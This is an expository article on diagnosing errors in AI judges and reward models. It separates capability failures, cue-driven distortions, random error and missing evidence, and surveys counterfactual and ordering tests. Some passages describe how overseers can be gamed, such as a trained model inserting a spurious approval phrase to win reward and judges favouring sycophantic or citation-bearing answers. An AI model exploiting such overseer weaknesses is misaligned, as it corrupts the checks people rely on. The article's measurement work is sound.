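# Telling capability failures apart from systematic distortions in AI judges and reward models

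## How an AI judge can be wrong

An AI judge is a language model prompted or trained to compare or score answers and give its verdict in text. A reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a single number as a score, usually so that a training process can push another model towards higher-scoring answers. Developers turned to both because human grading is slow and expensive, and because older automatic metrics, which measure how closely a text matches a reference, work badly for questions with many good answers. According to *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026), the verdicts are now used to compare models, to filter machine-written training data, and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error from scores. An overseer is a judge or reward model whose verdicts check or train another AI system.

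Some of these verdicts are wrong, for different reasons. The judge may be unable to tell that an answer is mistaken, or it may be able to tell but still prefer that answer because it is longer or cites a book. The verdict may vary by chance from one call to the next, or the prompt may leave out the document that exposes the mistake. These causes need different fixes. A stronger model still can't use a document missing from its prompt, and averaging over repeated calls does not remove a bias towards citations. A single accuracy figure can't show which cause is at work. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) points out that even a change in the figure after someone replaces the judge may reflect more ability, a different bias or a difference in how the software reads the output.

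### Verdicts, scores and answer keys

Judges mostly work in one of two formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question with two answers and names the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer scoring, it receives one answer and grades it, often from 1 to 10. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) notes that the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of models, while single scores can miss small differences and may drift when the judge changes. The two formats can also disagree. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) asked two small OpenAI models for both kinds of verdict on 29 closely matched pairs of answers. The judges kept naming winners, although their average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other.

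Reward models typically score each answer separately. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) describes the usual construction as a language model that outputs a single score instead of text. The length of an answer can affect its score, but the order of two answers cannot, because the model never receives them together. Some papers call judges that write text "generative judges" and reward models "discriminative judges".

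To judge whether a verdict is wrong, a tester needs an answer key, which is a set of labels, taken as correct, for which answer is right or better. A key is easy to get for arithmetic, but for open-ended questions it usually comes from people, who often disagree. Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 labellers, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, two people agreed on 81% of the comparisons, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with people on 85%. So some of the verdicts that count as errors under such a key probably reflect differences of taste.

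### What a verdict should depend on

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, give the difference between inability and bias a formal shape. (Their paper introduces JudgeBiasBench, a collection of test items for judges and reward models.) Let Q stand for how well an answer does the task that the instruction sets. An ideal verdict on two answers is then a function of their quality and nothing else:

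verdict = f(Q₁, Q₂)

Answers also have features that do not bear on the task, such as verbosity, tone or formatting. Zhou and colleagues collect these under Z. The context in which the judge works, C, can carry irrelevant material too, for instance a sentence which states that 90% of people prefer the second answer. An actual verdict may depend on all of this:

verdict = f(Q₁, Q₂, Z₁, Z₂, C)

Zhou and colleagues call it a judgment bias when verdicts shift consistently with Z or C while Q₁ and Q₂ stay fixed. "Distortion" is the safer word, because the literature on judges uses "bias" much more broadly. A cue is the feature of the answer or the prompt that may cause the distortion.

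In a capability failure, which Zhou and colleagues call a judgment error, the judge bases its verdict only on quality, as it should, but gets the quality wrong because it lacks the knowledge or reasoning to assess it. The verdict is f(Q̂₁, Q̂₂), where Q̂ is the judge's estimate of Q. At least one of the two estimates is wrong, and the error need not involve Z or C.

The formulas have no term for chance, so the same input always yields the same verdict. They also assume that the prompt contains everything the judge needs to estimate Q. Neither assumption holds for real judges, so random error and missing evidence can also cause wrong verdicts.

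### One item, four causes

Zhou and colleagues illustrate their cues with a comparison of two decimals. One answer is that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, which is correct. The other is that 0.11 is greater than 0.9, with a made-up citation to the *Principles of Numeric Hierarchy* (Vol. 4). Suppose a judge picks the answer with the citation.

The judge may have picked the wrong answer because of a **capability failure**. In that case, it treats the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers, finds that 11 is more than 9, and concludes that 0.11 is larger than 0.9. It would pick the same answer without the citation.

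With a **distortion**, the deletion matters. The judge correctly picks 0.9 over 0.11 when both answers are plain, but switches to 0.11 when someone adds the citation to that answer. The citation changes only Z₂, not the quality of either answer, so the switch is due to Z₂.

**Random error** shows up when a judge gives a different verdict on the same prompt. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature, but setting it to zero does not make verdicts fully repeatable. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, set the temperature to zero for four judges, kept their versions fixed, and ran each comparison ten times. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user questions, the main judge (Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) flipped 4.9% of its verdicts on identical input. Across all the judges, the rate ranged from 0.13% to 9.7%.

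At the default temperature, Yagubyan ran 50 trials per pair and found that an average of 13.6% went against the majority verdict. Most users would probably see less disagreement, because Yagubyan chose pairs that were close in quality. Some of the disagreement may also be systematic, since the order of the two answers varied between trials and a bias towards the first position would have looked like instability. Averaging over repeated calls reduces the random part. In the same data, the majority of 11 calls matched the 50-call verdict with 95% probability on average.

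**Missing evidence** can make a capable judge wrong. If a user asks which of two software releases is newer, 0.9 or 0.11, the better answer is 0.11, because release 0.11 normally comes after release 0.9. A judge that sees the two answers without the question will reject the better one, even with flawless arithmetic, because it compares the numbers as decimals.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, report a real case of this kind. Someone asked for the average cost of building a second storey onto a house. An AI assistant looked up three relevant passages and replied that they did not answer the question. A judge that received only this reply found no error in any of three runs. When the same judge also received the passages, it flagged the reply and pointed to a passage that gives a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. Using a more capable judge did not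 make up for the missing source. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges, whose prices differed at least tenfold, on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that tests whether source documents support a text. The best judge scored 0.587 without the source, where 0.5 is chance, and the worst scored 0.775 with it.

The border between missing evidence and a capability failure is not always this clear. In an example from *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a judge approved the answer that Steve Carell voices a certain character in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*, and said this was well documented. The verdict was corrected using web search results that named Johnny Depp. You et al. would count this as missing evidence, because they group facts the judge doesn't know with files and program states missing from the prompt. Separating the two seems more useful for diagnosis, because another judge might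 have known the actor from its training data, but no judge can know what an absent passage contains. A failure is one of capability if a better-informed judge with the same prompt would have got the verdict right. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* also records cases where the verdict stayed wrong even though the search results contained the relevant evidence, which suggests that the judge's reasoning failed.

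Earlier research on debate, in which AI systems argue before a judge, drew a similar distinction. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) distinguishes set-ups where the judge is a weaker model than the debaters from set-ups where the judge may be just as strong but cannot read a text that the debaters can.

### Errors that repeat

Capability failures can be systematic, so an error that recurs isn't necessarily a distortion. A judge that reads the digits after a decimal point as whole numbers will do so on every run, and will rank 0.12 above 0.8. Its errors even lean one way, towards decimals with more digits. But the lean comes from a mistaken method of doing the task, not from the influence of a citation, tone or claimed majority.

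Yang and colleagues measured how strongly errors recur by calling the same judge several times on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs in which the worse answer often looks better on the surface. For judges from the Qwen3 family, the correlation between the errors of different calls was 0.94 to 0.97, where 1 would mean that every call fails on exactly the same items. With the smallest of these judges, taking a majority of five votes instead of one raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, so chance explains little of that judge's error. Repetition cannot show whether the rest comes from inability or from a bias toward answers that look better, since both would recur. Errors caused by missing evidence also recur, as they did in all three runs on the house extension.

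### Which errors count as bias

Zheng and colleagues distinguished inability from bias in a 2023 paper, though they did not formally define the distinction. They listed three biases, towards an answer's position, its length and the judge's own answers, and separately listed a limited ability to grade mathematics and reasoning. A model that cannot solve a problem will struggle to grade it, but GPT-4 also misgraded problems that it could solve.

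In one example, a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, for a total of $280. One answer gave $115 and the other $295. GPT-4, acting as judge, calculated the correct subtotals of $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and declared the second answer correct. When asked the question separately, it answered $280. GPT-4 also judged pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, with each pair shown in both orders. It accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of the 20 judgments, and did so less often when the prompt included a reference solution.

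The bookshop case doesn't fit either definition well. GPT-4 could evidently do the sum, but the proposed total misled it, and the total, unlike length or tone, is what the judge was supposed to assess. Zheng and colleagues classify the case as a capability failure, which makes sense if the capability is grading, because a judge must keep its own calculation separate from the answer it is checking. A model that can solve a problem may therefore not be able to grade others' solutions.

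Later collections of test items used "bias" more broadly. *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) named six types, including "familiar knowledge bias", a preference for commonly known material over an answer that does exactly what the instruction asks. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) named twelve, including "fallacy oversight", in which the judge ignores errors in the reasoning and attends only to the final result. The paper's appendix relates this to the model's "ability to recognize and avoid logical fallacies", which is a competence. The paper's main score makes failures of competence harder to separate from biases, because it records how often a verdict stays the same after an edit and uses no answer key. A judge that picks 0.11 both with and without the citation therefore counts as perfectly robust.

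In 2026, Zhou and colleagues reclassified both types from biases to judgment errors. Their example of fallacy oversight is an answer that claims the square root of 36 is 7 because 7 times 7 equals 36. A judge that accepts this answer has failed to check the multiplication, which explains the error without any influence from an irrelevant feature.

The reclassification is convincing for fallacy oversight. Bad reasoning makes an answer worse, so an edit that introduces it changes Q, and a distortion is by definition a shift that happens while Q stays fixed. In this test, the edit breaks the reasoning of the better answer, which makes the other answer the better one. When Lukassen and colleagues reran the tests of Ye and colleagues, they therefore counted a changed verdict as correct here, unlike in the other tests, where the verdict should stay the same. They still kept fallacy oversight in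 their list of biases.

"Familiar knowledge" is more open to dispute. The example in Zhou and colleagues' paper asks for the meaning of "I was too shy. I just kept the ice there." The good answer says that the speaker left an awkward silence unbroken. The bad one says that the person made an effort to start a conversation, which is roughly what "break the ice" means and the opposite of what the sentence means. Zhou and colleagues treat a judge that accepts the bad answer as having failed to detect the misunderstanding. But Park and colleagues had defined the type as a pull towards familiar text, which could sway even a judge that understands the sentence. Both accounts predict the same wrong verdict here. Asking the judge what the sentence means, without showing it any candidate answers, would help to choose between them. A wrong explanation would suggest that the judge can't understand the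 sentence. A correct one would favour the familiarity account without proving it, because GPT-4 also got the price of the books right when it had no answers to grade.

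## Deciding which cues are irrelevant and stating the question causally

A tester has to decide what quality consists of before looking for distortions. Lists of biases don't settle this, because they can conflict. Zhou and colleagues count "concreteness" as a bias, meaning a preference for answers with specific details such as numbers and technical terms. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) includes "vagueness", a preference for many general claims over a few specific ones. A judge that rewards specific answers is therefore biased by the first list's standard but not by the second's.

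The lists conflict less when you consider the tasks. Zhou and colleagues illustrate concreteness with an answer claiming that 0.110 is 0.20 greater than 0.90, where the extra digits add nothing true. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested vagueness on questions about language-processing research, where the person asking wants the details. The relevance of citations also depends on the task. A made-up reference doesn't help anyone compare 0.9 and 0.11. But in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) had four language models judge answers to scientific questions with a prompt that told them to assess "appropriate use of citations", so a judge that ignored citations would be making an error.

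Whether a cue is irrelevant to a task is a decision someone has to make. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) informally describes a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something "an analyst thinks shouldn't matter", and leaves that judgment to the analyst. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) argues that spuriousness can't be meaningfully defined without domain knowledge. It helps to write the decision down before seeing any verdicts, because it is tempting to call a cue irrelevant only after the judge turns out to follow it.

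### The diagram and the effect

A causal diagram shows where the suspected influence enters. It has five parts: the task, the content of the answer, the cue, the context and the verdict. Arrows run from the task and the content to the verdict, because a good judge compares what the answer says with what the task asks. The task and the content also affect cues such as length. A request for an overview gets a longer answer than a request for a date, and more points take more words. Citations and correctness can be correlated without either causing the other, because a careful writer may both get the answer right and cite sources.

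In a causal diagram, the suspected systematic distortion is the arrow that runs directly from the cue to the verdict. If the cue is in the prompt, such as a claimed majority opinion, the arrow starts from the context instead. A capability failure is a problem with the arrow from content to verdict.

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) draw a similar diagram for reward models and add the true quality of the answer. In their model, quality depends only on the question and on attributes such as factuality and relevance. They assume that this dependence would stay the same if the labellers or the systems that write the answers changed. The links between quality and features such as length or formatting might not stay the same.

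The effect of a cue is then the difference between the verdict with it and the verdict without it, with everything else held fixed, averaged over many items:

effect = average of [V(task, content, cue, context) − V(task, content, no cue, context)]

For a reward model, V is the score. For a judge that compares two answers, V can be the probability of choosing the answer that carries the cue. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) defines the same quantity for reward models and calls it an average treatment effect, the term used in medical trials. Ordinary data never contain both terms of the difference, because a given answer either has the citation or lacks it. Someone has to produce the other version, usually by having a language model rewrite the answer. The result is a counterfactual pair, two versions of one judging task that differ, as far as possible, only in the cue.

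Adding citations to answers that lack them may have a different effect from deleting them from answers that have them. Reber and colleagues found substantial differences between adding and removing some attributes. A tester who worries that a system will learn to add citations should estimate the effect of adding them.

### Why a correlation between length and score is not enough

Checking whether the longer answers in an existing set score higher takes much less work, but they may score higher because they contain more. In that case, length affects the score through content, and the judge is working as intended.

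Reber and colleagues showed that simply comparing the average scores of texts with and without a cue can badly misestimate the cue's effect. They added typos to film reviews, but only to those that began with a vowel. A review's first letter should make no difference to a reward model's score, yet the more typos they added, the larger the apparent penalty for starting with a vowel. A controlled comparison kept the estimate near zero. They ran a similar test of length on a model that classifies reviews as positive or negative. As they resampled the reviews to make the long ones increasingly likely to be positive, the simple comparison showed a growing effect of length, although the classifier had not changed.

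The simple comparison also gave much larger effects of length than the controlled one for several leading reward models. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" in rewards may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. Park and colleagues had trained one of the models to resist length and other biases, but its improvement over an older model was smaller than the simple comparison implied.

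Length and quality can be so closely correlated that no analysis of the existing answers can separate them. In the human comparisons of *JudgmentBench* (2026), the answer constructed to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of cases. A judge that always chose the longer answer would have beaten the human annotators, who preferred the better answer 66.9% of the time. Twelve of the annotators later judged versions with the lengths reversed. If we assume that the original result equals Q + L and the new one Q − L, where L is the contribution of length and Q is everything else, we can solve for both. *JudgmentBench* acknowledges that this still does not separate length bias from substantive quality. This is probably because shortening an answer also removes content, so L includes some of the effect of substance.

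Statistical controls account only for variables that someone has measured. Hou and colleagues analysed 12,249 pairs of scientific answers and controlled for order, length and the amount of unique content. An increase of one standard deviation in the diversity of cited sources was associated with a 1.8-point higher chance that human experts would choose the answer. For the four language models, which could not open the sources, the increase was 5.2 to 7.5 points. The models may well favour varied citations in themselves. But answers that draw on varied sources may also be more accurate, and none of the controls measures accuracy.

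### Counterfactual invariance

If a cue really is irrelevant, its effect should be zero. Veitch and colleagues state a stricter requirement, which they call counterfactual invariance. Let X(z) be the input as it would have been if the cue had the value z and all else had stayed the same. A predictor f is invariant to the cue if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

An irrelevant cue can change a judge's scores on individual items even when its average effect is zero. If citations raise the scores of half the answers by one point and lower the rest by one point, the effects cancel out on average, but the judge fails on every item.

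Correlation can mislead in both directions, as Eisenstein shows with restaurant reviews. If reviewers like pizza, the word "pizza" predicts a positive review, although replacing it with "sushi" would not change the sentiment. If negated phrases are equally common in good and bad reviews, the word "wasn't" does not predict the sentiment, yet removing it from "wasn't great" reverses the meaning. So the lack of a correlation between a cue and a judge's scores does not show that the cue has no effect on them.

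Veitch and colleagues show that invariance produces a detectable pattern in ordinary data, and that the pattern to check for depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. Suppose readers vote on how helpful a review is, so that the text causes the label. If an outside factor, such as the type of product, links the cue to the label, an invariant model's scores should have the same distribution with and without the cue. If annotators instead write a text to fit a label they were given, the distributions need to match only among texts with the same label. Passing such a check is necessary for invariance but doesn't prove it. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) presents a training method meant to produce invariance and reports that average reward stayed almost flat across preferred answers of different lengths, which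 doesn't prove invariance either.

Invariance alone doesn't make a judge good, since a judge that approves everything is invariant to every cue. A judge also needs to pass sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that should reverse the correct label. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) therefore distinguishes these from invariance tests.

### Cues that carry information

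Some features affect quality but don't determine it. Joshi, Pan and He (2022) separate two properties of a feature in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* Its probability of necessity is the chance that the correct label would change if the feature were different. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label. A director's name in a film review is low on both. The word "not" is often necessary, since removing it can reverse the meaning, but it is rarely sufficient. A model that learns to treat "not" as a sure sign of a contradiction has a fault, but an invariance test is the wrong way to find it, because a good model's output should change when "not" is removed.

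When a task asks for sources, deleting an answer's citations should lower the judge's verdict, but adding a made-up citation should not rescue a wrong answer. Another test is to give the judge right and wrong answers that all contain citations and see whether it can tell them apart. Joshi and colleagues warn that the result of this kind of test depends on what else differs between the examples. They tested a language model on pairs of sentences that share most of their words, although one sentence does not follow from the other. The model got 93.6% of the pairs right in one collection and 56.2% in another, whose sentences also required more grammatical knowledge.

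Citations can be informative even when the task does not ask for them. Suppose that half of all answers are right, and that citations appear in 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. A judge that knows nothing else sees an answer with a citation. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the answer is right is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 67%

The judge should therefore raise its estimate that the answer is right from 50% to 67%. If there is no citation, it should lower its estimate to 25%, because 20% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones lack one. A controlled test that compares the same answer with and without a citation finds a difference of 42 percentage points, although the citation has no bearing on whether the answer is correct. By the definition used here, the judge is badly distorted, even though it reasoned well from the information it had.

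The more a judge can learn from the content, the less the citation should move it. In odds, a citation multiplies the belief by 2 and its absence divides it by 3, provided that the citation and the evidence in the content are independent once one knows whether the answer is right. For an answer that is in fact wrong, this gives:

| Odds against the answer, from its content | Belief with citation | Belief without | Effect of the citation |
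|---|---|---|---|
| Even (the judge can't tell) | 67% | 25% | 42 points |
| 9 to 1 | 18% | 4% | 15 points |
| 99 to 1 | 2% | 0.3% | 2 points |

A large effect may thus be a symptom of ignorance, which is why some experiments vary the cue and the judge's knowledge together.

Relying on citations can do harm even when the judge's reasoning is sound. In this example, a judge that approves exactly the answers with citations is right 70% of the time. An invariant judge with no other knowledge would be right only half the time, so invariance lowers accuracy here. Veitch and colleagues likewise note that an invariant predictor can discard information that would be useful everywhere. But if the system under judgment learns to add a citation to every answer, right or wrong, the judge's 67% belief that a cited answer is right is no longer justified. The judge then approves everything, and its accuracy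 drops to 50%.

Veitch and colleagues observed a decline of this kind when they trained a model to predict which product reviews readers would find helpful. The model learned to rely on the link between a review's sentiment and its helpfulness votes. When the researchers reversed that link in the test data, the model's accuracy fell below chance.

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built training data with an irrelevant cue: the phrase "Yes, you are right." opened 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. They trained an ordinary reward model on this data, used it to train a language model, and then drew 50 answers from the language model for each test question. For 92.67% of the questions, all 50 answers contained the phrase. Part of this effect came from an earlier step, in which they trained the language model to imitate the preferred answers.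 But when they used one of their causally trained reward models instead, the figure was 19.78%.

Even in this experiment, it is debatable whether the cue is irrelevant. In the question template, the user proposes the correct answer and asks for confirmation, so "Yes, you are right" is true. Wang and colleagues treat the phrase as flattery, but it could also count as part of the content.

Whether a judge's verdicts should be invariant to an informative cue depends on how people will use them. It may be acceptable for the judge to rely on citations in a one-off comparison of answers whose writers knew nothing of the judge. But if the verdicts train the system that writes the answers, citations will probably stop being a sign of a good answer, so the tester should treat them as irrelevant even though they are informative today.

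### Human preference as the yardstick

For many features, such as a list format, it is hard to say from first principles how much they should count, so Bharadwaj and colleagues asked people. They studied five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote answers to 100 questions to show more of it, then rewrote those versions to show less. Three people chose between the two rewrites by majority vote. Four reward models, all trained on the same preference dataset, and three language-model judges also evaluated the pairs.

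The skew rate is the share of pairs in which a model prefers the version with more of the feature. The miscalibration rate is the share in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's. Across all the features, models and people disagreed on 39.4% of pairs.

The reward models disagreed with people least on structure, at about 15%. They preferred the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, and people preferred it about as often. Whether this preference counts as a distortion depends largely on the standard used. Under strict invariance, which requires that structure have no effect, it would be a massive distortion, but there is little to correct if the models are meant to match human preferences.

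For vagueness and jargon, the reward models disagreed with people on more than 50% of pairs. They chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, while people chose it 20.9% of the time. Unrelated verdicts with these rates would disagree on about 49% of pairs, so the reward models matched human judgments on jargon no better than chance. Their training data may be part of the cause. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from that data, people preferred the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer contained it. This weak association resembles the one in the citation example, except that the reward models seem to have exaggerated it.

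The vagueness result is harder to classify. The instruction for the vague version asked for a broad overview without enough detail, while the other instruction asked for more depth. The two versions therefore differ in content, and a model that prefers the vague one may be failing to detect the missing detail, which would be a capability failure. Three of the researchers labelled these pairs themselves because the questions required expertise.

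A model and people can favor sycophantic answers at similar overall rates but disagree about individual answers. The reward models chose sycophantic versions somewhat less often than people did, but disagreed with them on about 40% of pairs. The language-model judges preferred the sycophantic version in roughly 75–85% of cases, compared with about 50% for people.

Some of the disagreement comes from the human raters. Bharadwaj and colleagues report agreement among the three raters on a scale where a unanimous vote counts as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. Vagueness scored 85.7%, but sycophancy scored 74.1% and length 71.9%. Raters choosing at random would average 75%. For sycophancy and length, the majority label on any single pair is therefore weak evidence of what people in general prefer, and the miscalibration rates deserve little trust. The overall rates are more informative.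 The reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. Because these were controlled pairs, the models' preference for length is hard to dismiss as an artefact of the kind Reber and colleagues describe.

### When the raters are swayed too

A more basic objection is that the features that distort an AI judge's judgments may also distort people's. If a feature distorts both in the same way, the miscalibration rate is zero. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) proposes that raters are more likely to believe a statement when it sounds assertive, and that complex language makes the writer seem knowledgeable.

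Votes on answers with citations provide similar evidence. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from the public on answers by AI systems with web search. In a subset of about 800 conversations, the researchers checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Supporting citations predicted a vote for the answer with a coefficient of 0.285, and irrelevant ones with a coefficient of 0.273. Miroyan and colleagues stress that this is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that the irrelevant citations won votes. But it gives little reason to think that users checked them.

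Better raters reduce the problem. On *SciArena* (2025), a platform where researchers compare answers about scientific literature, voters clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations. Length also predicted their votes less strongly than it did on Search Arena, with a coefficient of 0.141 compared with 0.33.

When correctness can be checked, the tester can define quality by the task instead of by human votes. *Style Over Substance* (2023) did this by planting factual errors in answers, so that the correct version was known in advance. Crowd workers rated the different versions similarly, which suggests that they hardly checked the facts. GPT-4 separated the versions more clearly, but it still rated answers with several minor errors above short, correct ones (1206 against 1096 on the Elo scale, which is computed from wins and losses). It sometimes preferred a version with major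 errors even after detecting them. Some of these verdicts might have seemed normal if compared with human votes, but they look wrong when checked against the planted errors. This does not hold in every case, because the instructions also asked for detail, and a short answer offers less of it.

The same approach works for arithmetic, code that has tests, and summaries that can be checked against their source. It does not work for the tone of a condolence letter or the choice between a list and a paragraph. For these, the tester still needs human raters, preferably ones who know the subject and can open the sources, and should report a gap as disagreement with those raters rather than as error.

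## Testing whether the judge can tell better answers from worse

If a judge approves a wrong answer that includes a citation, its verdicts on answers without citations help show whether it could have caught the error. The tester therefore first measures the judge's competence on answers where the suspected cue is absent or equally present, using an answer key that defines quality for the task.

A judge that compares answers can be tested on two identical answers, on pairs with increasingly large differences in quality, and on those same pairs in both orders. A reward model needs only the second test because it scores each answer separately.

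### Identical answers

If a judge may declare a tie and sees the same answer twice, any preference it expresses is spurious. Zheng and colleagues already used this as a check in 2023. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, combined it with a test of usefulness on the same items. (Dark current is the signal that a light sensor produces in complete darkness.)

The test used 102 questions from RewardBench 2, a public benchmark, with 17 from each of six categories such as factuality and mathematics. The judge compared the benchmark's preferred answer with an identical copy and, in separate calls, with a rejected answer of similar length. A neutral prompt asked for the better answer, while a strict prompt allowed a choice only if one answer had a material advantage. A judge counted as useful only if the lower confidence bound on how often it picked the preferred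 answer reached .75, with ties counted as failures.

| Judge and prompt | Preferences between copies | Picked the preferred answer | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, neutral | 0 of 102 | .824 | .779 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, strict | 0 of 102 | .588 | .539 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, neutral | 0 of 102 | .873 | .833 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, strict | 0 of 102 | .794 | .745 |

All four combinations passed the identical-answer test, but both that used the strict prompt missed the usefulness threshold. Qwen3.6 missed it by only .005, so little can be concluded from that result. Qwen2.5 missed it clearly. Under the strict prompt, its wrong choices fell from 35 to 16 in 204 comparisons, but its ties rose from 1 to 67. The identical-answer test doesn't penalize excess ties, since a judge that always declares a tie would pass it perfectly.

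Zero preferences in 102 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.9%, at 95% confidence. Usami and colleagues later ran the same items on two other judges. Under the neutral prompt, one of them, gpt-oss-120b, preferred one copy in 2 of 102 trials, which put the upper bound on its true rate at 6.0%, above the 5% limit they had set. Both new judges passed the usefulness test under the strict prompt, so how much that prompt reduces usefulness depends on the judge.

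A judge can also pass overall and still do poorly in one category. On a further 485 items, another Qwen judge with the strict prompt picked the preferred answer in 80% of comparisons, but in only 38% of those that tested precise instruction following.

Duplicates are an easy case because a judge can detect that two texts match without assessing either. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, returned a tie on all 40 calls with duplicates of ordinary text, but it never did so when Usami and colleagues gave it 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements. It also chose one of two blank answers as better on all 80 such calls. Pooling the blank and ordinary duplicates would give a false-preference rate of 67%, although the rate was 100% for blank answers and 0% for ordinary text.

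Passing this test does not rule out a position bias either. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash declared a tie on every pair of identical answers, but the order of the answers affected their verdicts when only one answer had citation formatting.

### Pairs with a growing quality gap

To find out how small a difference a judge can detect, Usami and colleagues wrote ten tasks with five requirements each. Each answer in a series met all the requirements the previous one met plus one more, so the better answer in any pair was known in advance. When two answers differed by one requirement, Llama-3.1-8B picked the better one in 61% of comparisons, Qwen2.5-14B in 100% and Qwen2.5-32B in 94%. When they differed by five, all three models always picked the better one.

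Another way to get answers of known relative quality is to damage good ones. The *DHP Benchmark* (2024) introduced minor and major errors into characters, words and sentences, and checked whether the scores fell accordingly. *MAWILE* (2026) reports both how the judge responds to damage and how unstable its verdicts are. In one of its set-ups, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna changed 2.3% of its verdicts when the judgment was repeated and 6.0% after rewording that kept the meaning. It moved its verdict in the right direction for only 62.9% of damaging edits.

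The ladder also shows that a debiasing prompt can make a judge report fewer real differences. With the neutral prompt, Qwen2.5-32B expressed a preference in .258 of its calls on pairs that met the same requirements. The strict prompt reduced this to 0, but it also reduced detection of the smallest gap from .940 to .500, and the judge called the missed cases ties. The strict prompt may have made the judge treat the difference as too small to count, or it may have made the judge unable to detect it. Usami and colleagues note that two prompts are too few to decide between these explanations.

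Zhao and colleagues tested judges on 100 pairs of answers, using five prompts of increasing strictness. Both answers in each pair reached the same correct conclusion, but one omitted or weakened a step in its supporting evidence. Two annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it every time under the plainest prompt and 71.5% of the time under the fourth, which still allowed completeness of support to break a tie. The fifth prompt told the judges to declare a tie if two correct answers differed only in such details. Under that prompt, Claude chose the complete answer 11% of the time, and GPT-5.5 fell from 99% to 2%. The judges were mostly following instructions there, so Claude's drop under the fourth prompt is better evidence of a real loss.

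A judge's tie is a mistake only if the answer key shows that one answer is better. In another 100 pairs, one answer was just slightly more specific, and the annotators usually called a tie too, so the judges' ties on those pairs were probably appropriate.

Ties can also come from the scoring format. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored each answer on its own from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 67% of pairs tied. On 3,662 tied pairs where the answer key ranked one answer higher, direct comparison picked a winner 97.9% of the time and reached 78.5% accuracy. The tied scores therefore didn't show that GPT-5 was unable to tell the answers apart. A tester should try the other format before concluding that a judge lacks the ability.

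### Both presentation orders

Showing each pair in both orders separates a preference for an answer from a preference for a position. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) does this with verdicts on a five-step scale, from +2 (the first answer is much better) to −2 (the second is much better). Let q be the preference for one particular answer and b the preference for whichever answer comes first. The verdict is q + b when that answer comes first and −q + b when it comes second. Therefore

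q = (v₁ − v₂) / 2

b = (v₁ + v₂) / 2

where v₁ and v₂ are the two verdicts. If the judge returns +2 and then 0, both q and b are 1, so it slightly prefers the answer and slightly prefers the first position. If it returns +1 both times, q is 0 and position decided everything. The formulas treat the steps as equally large, and they can mislead near the ends of the scale because a verdict cannot exceed 2. Applied to 500 pairs per judge, they showed that a DeepSeek and a Qwen judge leaned a little towards the second position while still tracking quality. A Nemotron judge mostly followed its lean towards the first.

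If the judge can only name a winner or a tie, the tester counts patterns instead. Usami and colleagues did this for the 60 pairs whose answers met the same requirements:

| Judge | Same answer wins twice | Same position wins twice | Tie in one order only | False-preference rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 58 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27 | 32 | 1 | .992 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 | 5 | 21 | .258 |

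The rate is the share of individual calls that express a preference, so a pair with one tie counts as half. Llama and the smaller Qwen have almost the same rate for different reasons. The order of the answers determined Llama's choice in 58 of 60 pairs. The smaller Qwen chose the same answer in both orders in 27 pairs, so something in the wording affected its choice. That could be an irrelevant feature, or a real merit that the list of requirements left out.

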